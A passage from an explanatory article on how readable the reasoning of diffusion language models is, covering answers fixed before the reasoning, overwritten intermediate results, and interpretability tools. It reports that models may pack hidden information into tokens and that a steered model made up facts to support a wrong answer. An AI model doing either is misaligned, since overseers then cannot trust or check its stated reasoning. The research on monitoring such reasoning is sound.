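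A draft can also pass the rule and still be hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models' reasoning will be harder to read than that of autoregressive models, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning, but they haven't tested this. They consider a stricter rule that would limit how much text a model may produce per pass. A sentence per pass seems fine to them, while 10,000 tokens seems worrying. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens fall between the two. They also mention that such a limit could backfire, because it gives a model more incentive to pack hidden information into each token.

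### Reasoning that disappears from the text

The researchers' own summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, points out that readable snapshots don't guarantee that anyone understands the process. Engels and colleagues looked for examples where the process differed from the finished text.

In one, they asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. At the third step, the model's predictions were a roughly even mixture of two versions of the text, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, so the text after the answer was shifted by one position between them. At the fourth step, the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count.

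Another prompt asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, but with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore doesn't show the 3 that the calculation depended on.

These are selected examples, and the researchers don't know how often such things happen. The model also sometimes settles on an answer and the words around it before the reasoning is complete, and then fails to correct them.

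### Does the reasoning come before the answer?

Plain masked diffusion models make the order of writing easy to measure, because each token is final once chosen. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when LLaDA-8B fixed its answers to contest maths problems. With 512 positions to fill, the model fixed the answer before it had written half of the reasoning that precedes it in the text in 73.9 per cent of responses. Typically, it wrote 77 per cent of its reasoning after fixing the answer.

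How much of its reasoning a diffusion model writes after the answer depends on the model and the number of positions available. With 1,024 positions, the typical share for LLaDA fell to 2 per cent. Dream's share was 2 per cent or less at every length tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily help. On school-level maths, the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the share of LLaDA responses that fixed the answer first from 15.9 to 24.5 per cent.

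Yeom and colleagues tested whether the early answer itself does harm. They turned 640 maths questions into multiple-choice problems with one position reserved for the answer, and stopped the model from filling that position until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have chosen at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Reasoning token blocked | Answer blocked |
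|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, so at least some of the later reasoning can improve an answer that the model has not yet fixed. But reserving a position for the answer makes early answering a bigger problem than usual. Dream filled that position almost immediately, whereas it fixed its answer much later in ordinary maths solutions.

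A diffusion model can also fill in its reasoning before its answer when the answer is printed first, which helps the reader. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) told models to print the answer before the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 67 per cent in relative terms for Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and by up to 46 per cent for Dream, but by no more than 14 per cent for LLaDA. On the simplest of the researchers' own arithmetic problems, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps, and on the hardest after about 203. When the researchers forced it to write from left to right, it filled in the answers to the hardest problems after about 13 steps.

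LLaDA thus tends to delay low-confidence answers, wherever they appear in the text. But confidence is an unreliable guide to when more reasoning is needed. In the contest maths test with 512 positions, LLaDA usually settled its answers early and got only 27.5 per cent right. On the hardest arithmetic problems, where it settled its answers latest, it was almost always wrong.

A diffusion model may have worked out its answer even when the answer appears before the reasoning. Each forward pass processes the whole question, so the model can do a lot of computation over several passes before any readable reasoning appears. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that up to 99 per cent of answers could be decoded correctly with half the usual steps. Yeom and colleagues stress that the decoding record shows when tokens became visible, not when the network finished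 computing them.

Autoregressive models have a similar problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to support that answer. So left-to-right text isn't a complete record of the reasoning either, although it does show which words were available when the model wrote each new one.

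### Looking inside the network

If the text is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning, researchers can study the network directly. Most tools for this come from work on autoregressive models, and *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes such research on masked diffusion as "still emerging". Several tools seem to transfer to diffusion models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's vectors down into a small number of active features, and found features that people could interpret. Changing these features often steered the output better than the same method in autoregressive models.

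A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, so interpreting it also involves finding the step at which something happens. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) hid information from LLaDA, restored its internal vectors at one layer and step, and measured how much this helped it recall a fact. On average across only eight facts, the information became recoverable at particular steps in the middle of the denoising process. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a similar method and found that LLaDA retrieves facts in its early layers. It found the same pattern in Dream.

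*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the reasons a model writes match the real ones. It estimates how much each fact in the prompt pushed a small diffusion model towards its answer on puzzles that required linking several stated facts. The support came mainly from the facts on the right path when the solution was correct, and from the facts the model cited when it was wrong. This is only weak evidence that the cited reasons were real, because where the cited facts differed from the right path, the estimates didn't show which had more influence. There were also only 69 wrong solutions.

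Another option is to build a model that is easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model that sends every prediction through a layer of explicit concepts. One reason it gives for using diffusion is that, when someone changes a concept, a diffusion model can express that concept anywhere in the text, while an autoregressive model has to act on it in the next token.

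Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect them to work less well as models grow.

### More evidence, or a harder puzzle?

A reader with a diffusion model's saved drafts could see when the model settled on its answer and which alternatives it considered and dropped. Engels and colleagues suggest that if a model settles on an answer in one step and then takes many more to write a convincing explanation, it probably used a simpler method than the one it describes. They think access to the drafts might make diffusion models easier to check than autoregressive ones, but they haven't tested this.

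The drafts are also much harder to follow. In a 256-token autoregressive text, each token can depend only on earlier ones, so there are 32,640 possible influences between tokens. In a canvas finished in 12 steps, every position in one draft can influence every position in the next, so there are 720,896. Even a full record gives only a partial order of the tokens, because of the large groups that Asaria and colleagues observed. There is far more to read, too, since the drafts for an average answer of about 4,000 tokens add up to about 49,000.

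People disagree about whether a diffusion model's drafts are evidence of its reasoning or an obstacle to reading it, partly because they have different readers in mind. A reader who has only the finished text can't see the order of the reasoning or any intermediate results that the model overwrote. Having the drafts makes it possible to recover much of this, but it takes extra work.

So far, the finished text seems to be enough to answer some questions about a diffusion model's reasoning. Engels and colleagues gave the text to another model and asked it, for example, whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer or which theorem a solution relied on. That model did about equally well with text from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter.

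But these answers spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another. Nobody has yet run the same test on reasoning that fits inside a single canvas, where the drafts matter most. Larger canvases would let a model do more of its reasoning within one canvas, and Engels and colleagues warn that different training could also make the vectors harder to read.
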